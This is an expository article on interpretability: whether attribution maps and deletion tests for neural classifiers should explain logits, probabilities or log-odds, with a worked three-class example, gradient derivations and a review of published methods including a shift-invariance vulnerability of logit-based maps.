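# Which classifier output to explain: the predicted class's logit or the probability of another class

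## Classifier outputs, attribution maps and deletion tests

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or e-mails into spam and non-spam. Most classifiers for images and text are now neural networks, and it is hard to tell from the answer alone which parts of the input led to it. One way to find out is an attribution map, which gives each feature of the input (a pixel, a patch or a word) a score for how much it contributed to one number the model produced. The scores for a photograph can be laid over it as a heatmap.

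A classifier with 1,000 classes computes 1,000 raw scores and converts them into 1,000 probabilities, so an attribution map could explain any of 2,000 numbers. The explained output is the number the researcher chooses. Two maps of the same photograph, made with the same method on the same network, can disagree simply because they explain different numbers. Researchers must also choose an output when they evaluate the maps, because the best-known test removes the features with the highest attribution scores and measures how much an output falls.

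### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score, its logit, which can be any real number. The class with the highest logit is the predicted class. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{z_j}}$$

All the logits appear in the denominator of each softmax probability. The probability of "cat" can therefore drop because the cat logit fell or because the dog logit rose, whereas the cat logit is the score for that class alone. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the predicted class has both the highest logit and the highest probability.

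This example uses a classifier small enough to calculate by hand. It has three features, each equal to 1, and three classes. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features.

| Class | Weight of feature 1 | Weight of feature 2 | Weight of feature 3 | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.8756 |
| Dog | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0.1185 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.0059 |

Feature 1 mostly supports "cat", feature 2 supports "dog" a little more than "cat", and feature 3 adds 5 to every logit. Removing a feature sets it to 0, which takes its weight out of each logit. With all three features removed, every logit is 0 and every probability is one third.

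### How the main methods score features

The simplest map is the gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of a class's score with respect to each pixel and used its magnitude as the pixel's importance. They reasoned that the pixels with the largest derivatives need to change least to move the score. Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, much as multiplying a coefficient by its variable gives a term's contribution to a linear model.

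Both look only at the slope where the input happens to sit, and the slope there can be zero even though the feature did a lot of work. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat: at an input of 2 the gradient is zero. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ (for images, usually a black one) and adds up the gradients along the straight line to the real input $x$:

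$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then sum exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the gradient of a class's score with respect to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It averages the gradient over each map, uses those averages as weights to add the maps together, and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells for some of the networks in the paper.

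Shapley-value methods come from game theory. They add the features one at a time in every possible order and credit each feature with its average effect on the output. The number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. Above that, popular versions such as KernelSHAP estimate the values by sampling.

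This arithmetic works the same way for any output, whether it is the cat logit or the truck probability. For the cat logit of the worked classifier, the gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients from an all-zero baseline and the Shapley value all give the same map, (4, 1, 5), because the logit is linear and every feature equals 1. Any difference between two such logit maps therefore cannot come from the choice of method. The methods no longer agree for probabilities, because softmax is not linear.

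### Deletion and insertion tests

Nobody has a correct attribution map to compare a new one with, so researchers test maps by their consequences. The deletion test in its now-standard form comes from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, who built on earlier perturbation tests. It runs as follows:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Put a replacement value, such as a constant grey, in place of the highest-ranked feature or batch of features.
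3. Run the classifier on the altered input and write down the scored output, the one number the test tracks.
4. Carry on down the ranking until no features remain, or until a set share of them has gone.
5. Plot the scored output against the fraction removed, and take the area under the curve.

If the map put the important features first, the output should drop early and the deletion area should be small. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, write the area as a plain average,

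$$\text{deletion area} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} s(x_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the input without its $k$ highest-ranked features, $s$ is the scored output and $L$ is the number of removals. The map (4, 1, 5) ranks feature 3 first, then feature 1, then feature 2. Removing them in that order takes the cat logit from 10 to 5, then 1, then 0, for an average of 2. The reverse order gives 9, 5 and 0, an average of about 4.7, and so a worse grade.

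Insertion reverses deletion by starting from a blank or blurred input and restoring the features, most important first. A good map makes the output rise early, so a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for insertion because an oval region inserted onto a plain canvas can make a classifier output "balloon" with high probability, and blurring softens such edges. For deletion they used constant values, because a good classifier can often recover a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Gevaert and colleagues stop deletion after at most 15% of the pixels, because images look less like the training data as more of them is masked. The replacement value and the stopping point both affect the score, as does the quality of the map.

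Deletion tests also differ in which output they score. Petsiuk and colleagues track the probability of the predicted class. Gevaert and colleagues treat the logits as the model's actual output and track a logit, usually the highest one. Both call the procedure deletion, but the areas under their curves are on different scales and may rank attribution maps differently.

A deletion test can also score a different output from the one the map explains. The RISE paper compares its own maps with Grad-CAM maps by the area under the deletion curve, using the class probability. Grad-CAM as published explains a logit, so unless Petsiuk and colleagues changed it, they evaluated Grad-CAM's maps of the logit by the fall in probability.

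### The four candidates

Most maps explain the predicted class, but maps for other classes can be useful too. In one photograph of sheep, a network also reported a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep in the flock. Selvaraju and colleagues made separate maps for the cat and the dog in a single picture. In both cases, researchers picked the second class because it was interesting. To make many such maps without choosing each class by hand, an experimenter can draw a class, called the sampled class here, at random from those the model did not predict.

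The explained output can be the logit or the probability of either the predicted class or a randomly drawn class, which makes four candidates. The table gives the value of each in the example classifier, first with all features present and then with all removed, assuming the randomly drawn class is "dog".

| | Predicted class (cat) | Sampled class (dog) |
|---|---|---|
| **Logit** | 10, falling to 0 | 8, falling to 0 |
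| **Probability** | 0.8756, falling to 0.3333 | 0.1185, rising to 0.3333 |

Suppose an experimenter finds that maps of the predicted class's logit behave differently from maps of a sampled class's probability. These are the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table, so they differ in both quantity and class, and the experimenter cannot tell which difference was responsible.

In the worked example, the cat logit falls as the features are removed, while the dog probability rises. Comparing only these two outputs can be misleading, because neither softmax nor the switch of class causes the reversal alone. The cat probability falls just as the cat logit does, and the dog logit falls too. The rise appears only when softmax and the switch of class are combined. The same holds if the draw picks "truck", whose logit falls from 5 to 0 while its probability rises from 0.0059 to one third. Separating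 the two effects therefore requires both the logit and the probability for each of the two classes.

### What methods and software explain by default

The original papers do not agree on a default. Simonyan and colleagues used logits, and they are unusual in giving a reason, although it concerned another technique in the same paper, synthesising an image that maximises a class's score. Suppressing the other classes can raise a class's probability, so they maximised the logit to keep the result about the class in question. They also tried the probability and found the images less clear. Their argument may not carry over to attribution maps, but their gradient maps also use the logit. Selvaraju and colleagues likewise specify the logit, for whatever class the user names.

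RISE uses the probability. It hides random parts of the image many times and scores each pixel by the average probability of the class across the runs in which that pixel stayed visible. Sundararajan and colleagues define the function to be explained as having values between 0 and 1, which fits a probability but not a logit. However, they state the completeness result for any real-valued function that is differentiable almost everywhere, so the formula can also be applied to a logit.

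Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), found that most methods that pass gradients back through the network explain a single logit, while Integrated Gradients and most methods that perturb the input were designed for the probability. But programmers using PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, usually leave softmax out of their classifiers, so an explanation tool that uses the model's output directly will receive logits. Wang and Wang point to two popular toolkits, Captum and TorchRay, where people apply methods designed for probabilities to logits, apparently without noticing.

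Some implementations make the opposite change, from logits to probabilities. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) report finding this in implementations of Grad-CAM, whose original paper uses logits. Among later variants, Grad-CAM++ uses the exponential of the logit, and RSI Grad-CAM, which sums gradients along a path much as Integrated Gradients does, uses the probability. Lerma and Lucas also argue that Integrated Gradients has to use probabilities, because on logits it can give different maps for two networks whose probabilities are identical. If they are right, much everyday use of the method breaks a guarantee that made it attractive. Either way, readers can't tell from a method's name alone which output a published map explains.

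*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) treats the choice of output as a separate design decision. It analyses 26 methods that measure a feature's influence by removing it, and describes each by three choices: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it tracks, and how it condenses the results into scores. The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues recombined them to create more than 60 new methods. For the second choice, some methods track the model's error on the true label, while many of the best known, including SHAP, RISE and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for perturbed inputs), track the prediction.

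"Prediction" can still mean a logit, a probability or the log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which Covert and colleagues mention as an alternative to the probability. Statisticians often call the log-odds the logit, but in the worked classifier the log-odds of "cat" are 1.95, while its logit, in the sense used for neural networks, is 10.

Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist that begins with the model and the exact number being explained, such as a logit, probability or loss. One of their two sample reports explains a credit model's probability of default, and the other explains an image classifier's logit for the predicted class. Their survey also cites a measurement across six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between maps of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey advise first checking that both maps explain the same output before attributing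 such a disagreement to the methods.

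## What the gradient of each output measures

A map of the cat logit and a map of the cat probability can give the same feature opposite signs. This comes from the derivative of softmax, and it affects every method that takes gradients. Below, $\nabla z_c$ is the gradient of class $c$'s logit, meaning the list of its derivatives with respect to the input features. The logits of the classifier in the worked example are weighted sums, so these gradients are the weights, which are (4, 1, 5) for cat, (1, 2, 5) for dog and (0, 0, 5) for truck.

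### From logit gradients to probability gradients

Differentiating softmax with the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_c} = p_c(1-p_c), \qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_j} = -p_c\,p_j \quad (j \neq c).$$

A class's probability rises with its own logit and falls with any rival's, fastest for the likeliest rival. The input affects the probability only through the logits, so the chain rule combines the logit gradients, using these derivatives as weights:

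$$\nabla p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla z_c - \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \nabla z_j\Big)$$

The sum is a probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients, including class $c$'s own. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *ECSEL*, derive the same expression for a classifier that computes each class's score from a readable formula. They conclude that a feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class's score exceeds the average.

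In the worked classifier, the average for feature 1 is 0.8756 × 4 + 0.1185 × 1 + 0.0059 × 0, or 3.621. The averages for features 2 and 3 are 1.113 and 5. Subtracting these averages from cat's weights leaves (0.379, −0.113, 0), and multiplying that by cat's probability gives the first row of the right-hand column.

| Class | Gradient of the logit | Gradient of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (4, 1, 5) | (0.332, −0.099, 0) |
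| Dog | (1, 2, 5) | (−0.311, 0.105, 0) |
| Truck | (0, 0, 5) | (−0.021, −0.007, 0) |

The cat row shows the effect of changing only the quantity, from logit to probability. Feature 3 drops from the highest score to zero because it raises all three logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Feature 2's score turns negative because the feature adds 1 to the cat logit but 2 to the dog logit, making "cat" less likely. The logit column shows the effect of changing only the class. Features 1 and 2 swap places between cat and dog, but no score changes sign.

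### A contrast between a class and its rivals

Class $c$ appears twice in the formula, once on its own and once inside the average. Collecting its terms gives

$$\nabla p_c = p_c(1-p_c)\Big(\nabla z_c - \sum_{j\neq c} w_j \nabla z_j\Big), \qquad w_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_c}.$$

The weights $w_j$ are the other classes' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. The bracket compares class $c$ with a weighted average of the other classes, in which the most likely class counts most. Wang and Wang call this the weighted contrast and prove that explaining the probability with a gradient amounts to computing it. For cat, dog has 95.3% of the weight and truck 4.7%, so the contrast is (3.047, −0.905, 0). Multiplying it by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.109 here, gives the gradient in the table.

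Researchers had tried simpler contrasts before. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on the attribution method DeepLIFT, subtracts from each weight its average over all classes, so that a feature contributing equally to every class scores zero. This correctly removes feature 3 from the cat map, but it also removes feature 2, because cat's weight of 1 equals the average of 1, 2 and 0. The map then no longer shows that feature 2 favours dog. Another option is to subtract only the strongest rival's gradient, which gives (3, −1, 0) but ignores truck. The weighted contrast includes every rival and weights each one according to the model's predicted probabilities.

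Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, note that people already explained probabilities before Wang and Wang's paper. They see the paper's value more in showing what this existing practice computes than in introducing a new method. The same reasoning applies to input times gradient, and to Grad-CAM without its final step of setting negative values to zero, because both are linear in the gradient at a single input. A contrast of gradients therefore produces the corresponding contrast of maps.

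### What happens as the model becomes certain

The multiplier $p_c(1-p_c)$ peaks at 0.25, when the probability is 0.5, and goes to zero as the probability approaches 1. Suppose every weight in the worked classifier were five times as large. The logits would be 50, 40 and 25, and cat's probability would be 0.99995. The gradient of the cat logit would grow to (20, 5, 25) because the features would influence the logits more, but the gradient of the cat probability would shrink to about (0.0007, −0.0002, 0), leaving the probability map almost blank.

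This is the usual argument for explaining logits. Lerma and Lucas give it as the main drawback of using probabilities in Grad-CAM. In the later DeepLIFT paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje prefer the layer before softmax for a related reason.

The argument is weaker for a single map, though, because the multiplier is the same for every feature. It cannot change the features' order, which is all a deletion test uses, or the look of a heatmap rescaled for display. The shrinkage causes problems when someone compares raw scores between inputs, applies a fixed threshold, or adds gradients from predictions made with different confidence.

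*GAUGE* (2026) describes a classifier for inputs with missing parts, such as a heart scan without the accompanying patient data. The classifier fills in the missing parts, scores every part by its estimated effect on the predicted class's logit, and gives low-scoring parts less weight. The paper rejects scoring by log-probability because its gradient shrinks in confident models. But the gradient shrinks by the same factor for every part of an input, and when there are more than three parts, GAUGE standardises the scores within each input, which should cancel that factor. The objection therefore applies mainly to the two benchmarks with three parts or fewer, where GAUGE uses the raw scores.

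In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, once the other classes' combined probability falls below roughly 6 in 100 million, the computer rounds the predicted class's probability to exactly 1. The derivative $p_c(1-p_c)$ then becomes zero, while the much smaller derivatives $-p_c p_j$ remain nonzero. The computed map therefore omits the predicted class's own gradient and contains only the other classes' gradients with their signs reversed, an error that rescaling cannot fix.

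Confidence can also change the contrast. Eriksson and colleagues found no visible difference between contrastive and ordinary Grad-CAM maps for images where the runner-up class had almost no probability. They explain that the runner-up's probability in such images is often below 0.001 and much closer to that of the third-place class than to that of the first. The blend then spreads over many rivals, whose gradients partly cancel, leaving a result close to the gradient of the predicted class's logit. This is plausible for a network with hundreds of classes, but it depends on the cancellation. The gradients for a feature that raises every logit, like feature 3, would not cancel, and in the worked classifier dog dominates the blend however confident the model becomes.

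### The probability of a class the model did not predict

Now let $t$ be the predicted class, with a probability close to 1, and let $k$ be a sampled class. The average logit gradient is then almost entirely $\nabla z_t$, so

$$\nabla p_k \approx p_k\,(\nabla z_k - \nabla z_t).$$

If a network with 1,000 classes gives its predicted class a probability of 0.999, the other 999 classes share 0.001, so a sampled class gets about one in a million on average. Its multiplier is then about a thousandth of the predicted class's, which is only about 0.001.

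The gradient of another class's probability also subtracts the evidence for the predicted class. Feature 1 adds 1 to the dog logit, so the dog logit map gives it a positive score. The dog probability map gives it −0.311, because feature 1 also adds 4 to the cat logit and so makes "dog" less likely. (The approximation gives −0.356, which is somewhat off because cat's probability is only 0.876.) Both scores are correct, since the logit map measures the feature's effect on the dog logit and the probability map measures its effect on the probability of "dog".

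This is clearest in the truck map, where features 1 and 2 have no effect on the truck logit, so their scores of −0.021 and −0.007 consist entirely of evidence for cats and dogs with the sign reversed. Someone who took this map to show which features the model uses to identify trucks would be looking at evidence about the other two classes.

The same may be true of real networks. Eriksson and colleagues plotted the size of the logit gradient against the logit for 145 classes and 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and found that classes with higher logits tend to have larger gradients. They expect the dominant class's gradient to be around three to four times as large as the others. If that holds in general, $\nabla z_t$ outweighs $\nabla z_k$ in the formula above, and the probability map of a randomly drawn class is mostly the predicted class's map with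 the signs reversed.

With only two classes, the reversal is exact. Their probabilities sum to one, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and $\nabla p_2 = -\nabla p_1$. If the classifier in the worked example had no truck class, the probability maps would be (0.315, −0.105, 0) for cat and (−0.315, 0.105, 0) for dog. The logit maps would still be (4, 1, 5) and (1, 2, 5), which are not opposites. With more classes, the probability gradients must still sum to zero, but no two of them have to be opposites. When two classes hold nearly all the probability, their probability maps are nearly opposite, and Eriksson and colleagues saw this in bird photographs where the runner-up had a probability above 0.1.

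### Absolute values and clipping

The sign therefore carries much of the information in a probability map, and several common methods discard it. The gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues, for instance, keep only the magnitude. In the worked example, the magnitudes are (0.332, 0.099, 0) for the cat probability and (0.311, 0.105, 0) for the dog probability, so two maps with opposite meanings look nearly the same. Even the truck map ranks the features in the same order (1, 2, 3). With only two classes, the absolute maps would be identical.

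An experimenter who compares maps of absolute probability gradients for the predicted class and a sampled class may therefore find close agreement and conclude that the class hardly matters, when the agreement would come from taking the absolute value. Logit maps are less prone to this problem. In the example, all the logit gradients are zero or positive, so taking absolute values doesn't change them, and the features still rank differently for cat and dog.

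Clipping, which sets negative scores to zero, has nearly the opposite effect. The cat map becomes (0.332, 0, 0), the dog map (0, 0.105, 0) and the truck map blank, so the cat and dog maps no longer share any features. Grad-CAM clips after combining its feature maps rather than pixel by pixel, but it loses information in a similar way. When Eriksson and colleagues switched clipping off, the negative areas in ordinary Grad-CAM maps were much larger than the positive ones in all the images they show, so clipping would have hidden most of each map.

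Keeping the signs is not always enough to reveal a contrast between regions. Eriksson and colleagues also removed the absolute value from FullGrad, which adds together gradient information from all layers of a network. The resulting maps were negative everywhere, and the contrast appeared only after normalisation.

Dropping signs is sometimes justified. Each part of GAUGE's input is a vector of many numbers, whose effects on the logit can cancel. If one number contributes +3 and another −3, the sum is zero although the model responds to both, so GAUGE adds absolute values and gets 6. The paper notes that this total can overstate the part's net effect. Because the total measures only how strongly the output responds, not in which direction, it works for finding parts to ignore but can't show which class a part supports.

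### Log-probability and log-odds

Two other quantities lie between the logit and the probability. Their gradients follow from the formulas above:

$$\nabla \ln p_c = (1-p_c)\Big(\nabla z_c - \sum_{j\neq c} w_j \nabla z_j\Big), \qquad \nabla \ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = \nabla z_c - \sum_{j\neq c} w_j \nabla z_j.$$

The bracketed term is again the weighted contrast, so probability, log-probability and log-odds give the same map at any one input, apart from its overall size. The logit gives a different map.

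| Class | Gradient of the log-probability | Gradient of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.379, −0.113, 0) | (3.047, −0.905, 0) |
| Dog | (−2.621, 0.887, 0) | (−2.973, 1.007, 0) |
| Truck | (−3.621, −1.113, 0) | (−3.642, −1.119, 0) |

Taking the logarithm helps the sampled class most, because its multiplier changes from $p_k(1-p_k)$, which is close to zero, to $1-p_k$, which is close to 1. The predicted class gains little, since $1-p_t$ still approaches zero as the model becomes certain. The gradient of the log-odds has no multiplier, so it avoids this shrinkage for every class. Log-odds therefore suit anyone who wants to avoid vanishing gradients and keep the contrast with other classes. The logit also removes the shrinkage, but it loses the contrast.

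Lerma and Lucas found that Grad-CAM maps barely changed when they used log-probabilities instead of probabilities. This is expected because the two gradients at a given input differ only by the factor $p_c$, and rescaling the heatmap removes that factor. They did see a change for RSI Grad-CAM, where the factor varies along a path of inputs.

They also use the way networks learn to argue for probabilities. The usual training loss is the negative log-probability of the correct class, so the gradient of that class's probability captures a feature's whole effect on the loss, up to a multiplier. The gradient of the class's logit misses part of this effect because the loss also depends on the other classes' logits. This is a fair point against the logit, but it supports log-probability and log-odds just as well as probability, since any one of the three determines the loss.

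The strongest evidence that the multiplier can matter comes from a related problem, tracing a language model's answers back to the training documents it learned them from. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes gradients with respect to the model's parameters instead of its input, but softmax acts in the same way. Each token (a word or piece of a word) in a document is a separate prediction with its own confidence, and the document's score combines the gradients of all its tokens. When the gradients are of log-probability, tokens the model predicts confidently contribute little to the score, even when they state the fact being traced.

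Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible. In one setting, a simple gradient comparison using log-probabilities recovered 1% of the right documents. Switching to log-odds raised that to 35%, and also keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 100%. On an existing benchmark, they deleted the documents that an attribution method called TRAK ranked highest, then retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 40% when TRAK used log-odds, compared with 8% for the original version. These gains depend on adding up predictions of different confidence, so they are not evidence that log-odds would improve the order of features in a single gradient map, where every feature has the same multiplier.

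A two-class model may have just one logit, which the sigmoid function converts into the probability of the positive class. That logit is the log-odds, so its gradient already contrasts the two classes. Wang and Wang show that the single logit corresponds to the difference between the two logits of a softmax model. Explaining the logit therefore means something different for a spam filter with one output than for an image classifier with 1,000.

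### Integrated Gradients

Completeness holds for Integrated Gradients whichever output it explains, but the total it divides up is very different for a logit and a probability. For the worked classifier with an all-zero baseline, integrating numerically gives these maps, rounded to three decimals:

| Explained output | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 4 | 1 | 5 | +10 |
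| Cat probability | 0.645 | −0.103 | 0 | +0.542 |
| Dog probability | −0.424 | 0.210 | 0 | −0.215 |
| Truck probability | −0.221 | −0.106 | 0 | −0.327 |

The fixed sum keeps the predicted class's map from vanishing. With all the weights five times as large, the plain gradient of the cat probability had nearly disappeared, but its Integrated Gradients scores add up to 0.667, because the probability still rises from one third to almost 1. However, making the evidence five times as strong raises the total for the logit from 10 to 50, while the total for the probability rises only from 0.542 to 0.667 and can go no higher. Raw scores on the probability scale are therefore a poor guide to which of two confident predictions rests on more evidence.

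For a sampled class the sum is less informative. The dog and truck maps account for a fall in probability whose size depends as much on the baseline as on the input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is near zero, so that the scores can be read as dividing up the final output. In a large network, a sampled class usually has a probability near zero at the real input too, so its scores sum to almost zero. Individual scores can still be sizeable if the class's probability rises somewhere along the path, but the positive and negative scores must then nearly cancel.

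Wang and Wang say that explaining the probability still amounts to a weighted contrast, relying on a theorem that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. The theorem is that Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline equals input times gradient in networks where multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Many common networks have this property once their bias terms (the constants added in each layer) are removed. But Hesse and colleagues treat softmax as part of the training loss, so for a classifier the theorem is about logits. Probabilities do not scale in this way. Doubling the input in the worked example doubles the cat logit but raises the cat probability only from 0.876 to 0.982.

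The worked classifier has no bias terms and so provides a direct check. For the cat logit, both methods give (4, 1, 5), as the theorem requires. For the cat probability, input times gradient gives (0.332, −0.099, 0) and Integrated Gradients gives (0.645, −0.103, 0). Feature 1 outweighs feature 2 by a factor of 3.4 in the first map and 6.3 in the second, so no rescaling can turn one into the other. The equivalence fails in the form Wang and Wang need. What survives is an average of contrasts along the path:

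$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 p_c(1-p_c)\Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{j\neq c} w_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\Big)\,d\alpha,$$

with the probabilities, weights and derivatives all taken at the point $x' + \alpha(x-x')$.

The multiplier $p(1-p)$ and the blend of rivals both vary along the path. The multiplier is 0.222 at the baseline and 0.109 at the real input, so the early part of the path gets more weight. At the baseline, dog and truck are equally likely and the contrast is (3.5, 0, 0), so feature 2 contributes nothing there. Explaining the log-odds removes the multiplier but keeps the changing blend. The map is then (3.215, −0.570, 0), with a ratio of 5.6, so the blend causes most of the discrepancy in this example.

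To get an exact contrast from Integrated Gradients, a researcher can explain a difference of logits with fixed weights, such as the cat logit minus the dog logit. The method is linear, so the map of the difference is the difference of the two logit maps, here (3, −1, 0). When Integrated Gradients is applied to a probability, a feature that moves all logits equally at every point still scores zero, and the maps for the two classes in a two-class model are still exact opposites, as with the probability gradient.

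The varying multiplier may have a benefit. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) explained logits and split the path at the point where the logit had made 90% of its total change. For the image classifier Inception-v3, this point came 28% of the way along the path on average. Although the logit hardly changed over the rest of the path, that part produced attributions about 2.5 times as large overall as the first part did. Those attributions also looked noisier and did worse when the researchers removed pixels in order of attribution.

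Explaining the probability would make this flat stretch count for less if the probability there is close to 1, because the multiplier is then close to zero. But Miglani and colleagues warn that if the probability levels off at a middling value, the multiplier stays large, and the flat stretch can count for more relative to the rest. They derive this from the formula, leaving out the gradients of the other classes' logits, but all their measurements use logits.

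## Why a logit can change while every probability stays the same

Feature 3 of the worked classifier tops the cat logit map but scores zero in the cat probability map, because it adds 5 to every logit. This is a case of shift invariance: adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. To prove it, add $t$ to each logit. Every exponential in softmax then gains a factor of $e^t$, which cancels:

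$$\frac{e^{z_c+t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+t}} = \frac{e^t\, e^{z_c}}{e^t \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_c$$

The amount can vary with the input. If $g(x)$ is any function of the input, a network with logits $z_c + g(x)$ gives the same probabilities as the original for every input, including inputs with features removed. It therefore makes the same predictions and has the same training loss and the same probability gradients. Its logit gradients, however, change from $\nabla z_c$ to $\nabla z_c + \nabla g$. Here are four versions of the worked classifier that differ only by such a shift:

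| Added to every logit | Cat logit map | Dog logit map | Cat map minus dog map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (4, 1, 5) | (1, 2, 5) | (3, −1, 0) |
| $-5x_3$ | (4, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (3, −1, 0) |
| $-4x_1$ | (0, 1, 5) | (−3, 2, 5) | (3, −1, 0) |
| $+20x_2$ | (4, 21, 5) | (1, 22, 5) | (3, −1, 0) |

In all four versions, the probability of "cat" is 0.8756 and its gradient is (0.332, −0.099, 0), but any of the three features can rank highest in the cat logit map, depending on the shift. The last column stays the same because the difference between two logits equals $\ln(p_c/p_j)$. The probabilities therefore determine every difference between logits, but not the amount added to all of them.

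In an image network, the shift can also vary across the image. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, study HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that multiplies each feature map by its gradient cell by cell before adding the maps together. If the network's final layer is linear and has no bias terms, the cells of a class's HiResCAM map sum to its logit. Setpal and Liu prove that adding the same pattern of values to every class's map leaves the probabilities unchanged, since it changes every logit by the same amount.

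### What a logit gradient describes

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) concludes that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own" and may reveal nothing about how the model tells classes apart. But logit maps of ordinary networks usually look sensible, which is puzzling if they could look like anything.

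Their proposed answer starts from a different reading of the logit, as the logarithm of how likely the model considers this image and this class together, up to a constant. Rearranging softmax splits the logit into two terms:

$$z_c = \ln p_c + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The first term is the log-probability of the class given the image. Under this reading, the second measures how likely the image itself is. For "cat" in the worked example, the gradients of the two terms are (0.379, −0.113, 0) and (3.621, 1.113, 5), so most of the logit map comes from the second term, which has no effect on the training loss. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit maps look sensible because ordinary training happens to give the network a fairly good implicit model of how images of each class look.

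Srinivas and Fleuret tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one network to improve its implicit model of images, one to make it worse, one with a penalty on large gradients, and one normally. For each network, they replaced the pixels its gradient maps ranked lowest with the image's mean value and measured accuracy. The networks with the improved image model or the gradient penalty did best, and the one with the worsened image model did worst. The best two might simply have coped better with missing pixels, so Srinivas and Fleuret also used all four sets of maps to choose which pixels to replace for the normal network. The maps from the best two networks still beat the normal network's own. This would be hard to explain if logit gradients mainly described the decisions of the network that produced them.

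Srinivas and Fleuret advise against explaining single logits. They also recommend scoring pixel-removal tests by probability or accuracy, because a change in a logit partly measures how typical the altered image is under the model. For anyone who must use logit gradients, they suggest networks trained with one of the two helpful methods. In their main experiment, however, the method that improved the image model lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%.

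A trained network's logit map correctly describes how its logits respond to the input, so "meaningless" is too strong. The proof shows only that the map need not explain the probabilities. Probability gradients have a weakness too. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a tiny, very rapid ripple to the loss barely changes its value but can change its gradient enormously. Two networks must have the same probability gradients if their probabilities are exactly the same, but not if they are only nearly the same.

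### A network altered to mislead

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, added the same shift to every logit of VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The shift was 10 times the sum, across all channels, of the activations in the top-left position of the last pooling layer. Grad-CAM maps of the logits then highlighted the top-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while the maps of the probabilities did not change.

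More training would not remove the fault. The loss does not depend on the shared shift, so no error signal passes back through the added connection, and the rest of the network learns as it would have without it. Anyone who can upload a model to a public repository could make such a change without altering the predictions users see. Lerma and Lucas contrast this with a classifier that recognises horses by a watermark in the photographs. A map that highlights the watermark reveals a real flaw in that model, whereas the corner in their example has no special role in the altered network's decisions.

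Lerma and Lucas generally recommend explaining probabilities rather than logits. They consider the probability the network's intended output because training compares probabilities with the correct labels. Even the standard loss function that accepts logits applies softmax internally. They say methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, may do better with logits, while methods that add up gradients along a path, such as Integrated Gradients, can use probabilities.

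The exception is awkward because Grad-CAM is the method their altered network misleads. It also helps little with a single heatmap, since rescaling the heatmap usually undoes the shrinkage. Lerma and Lucas suggest log-probability as a third option, but log-odds would be safer, because they don't change when the same amount is added to every logit, and their gradients don't vanish.

### Sign collapse and a separate sigmoid head

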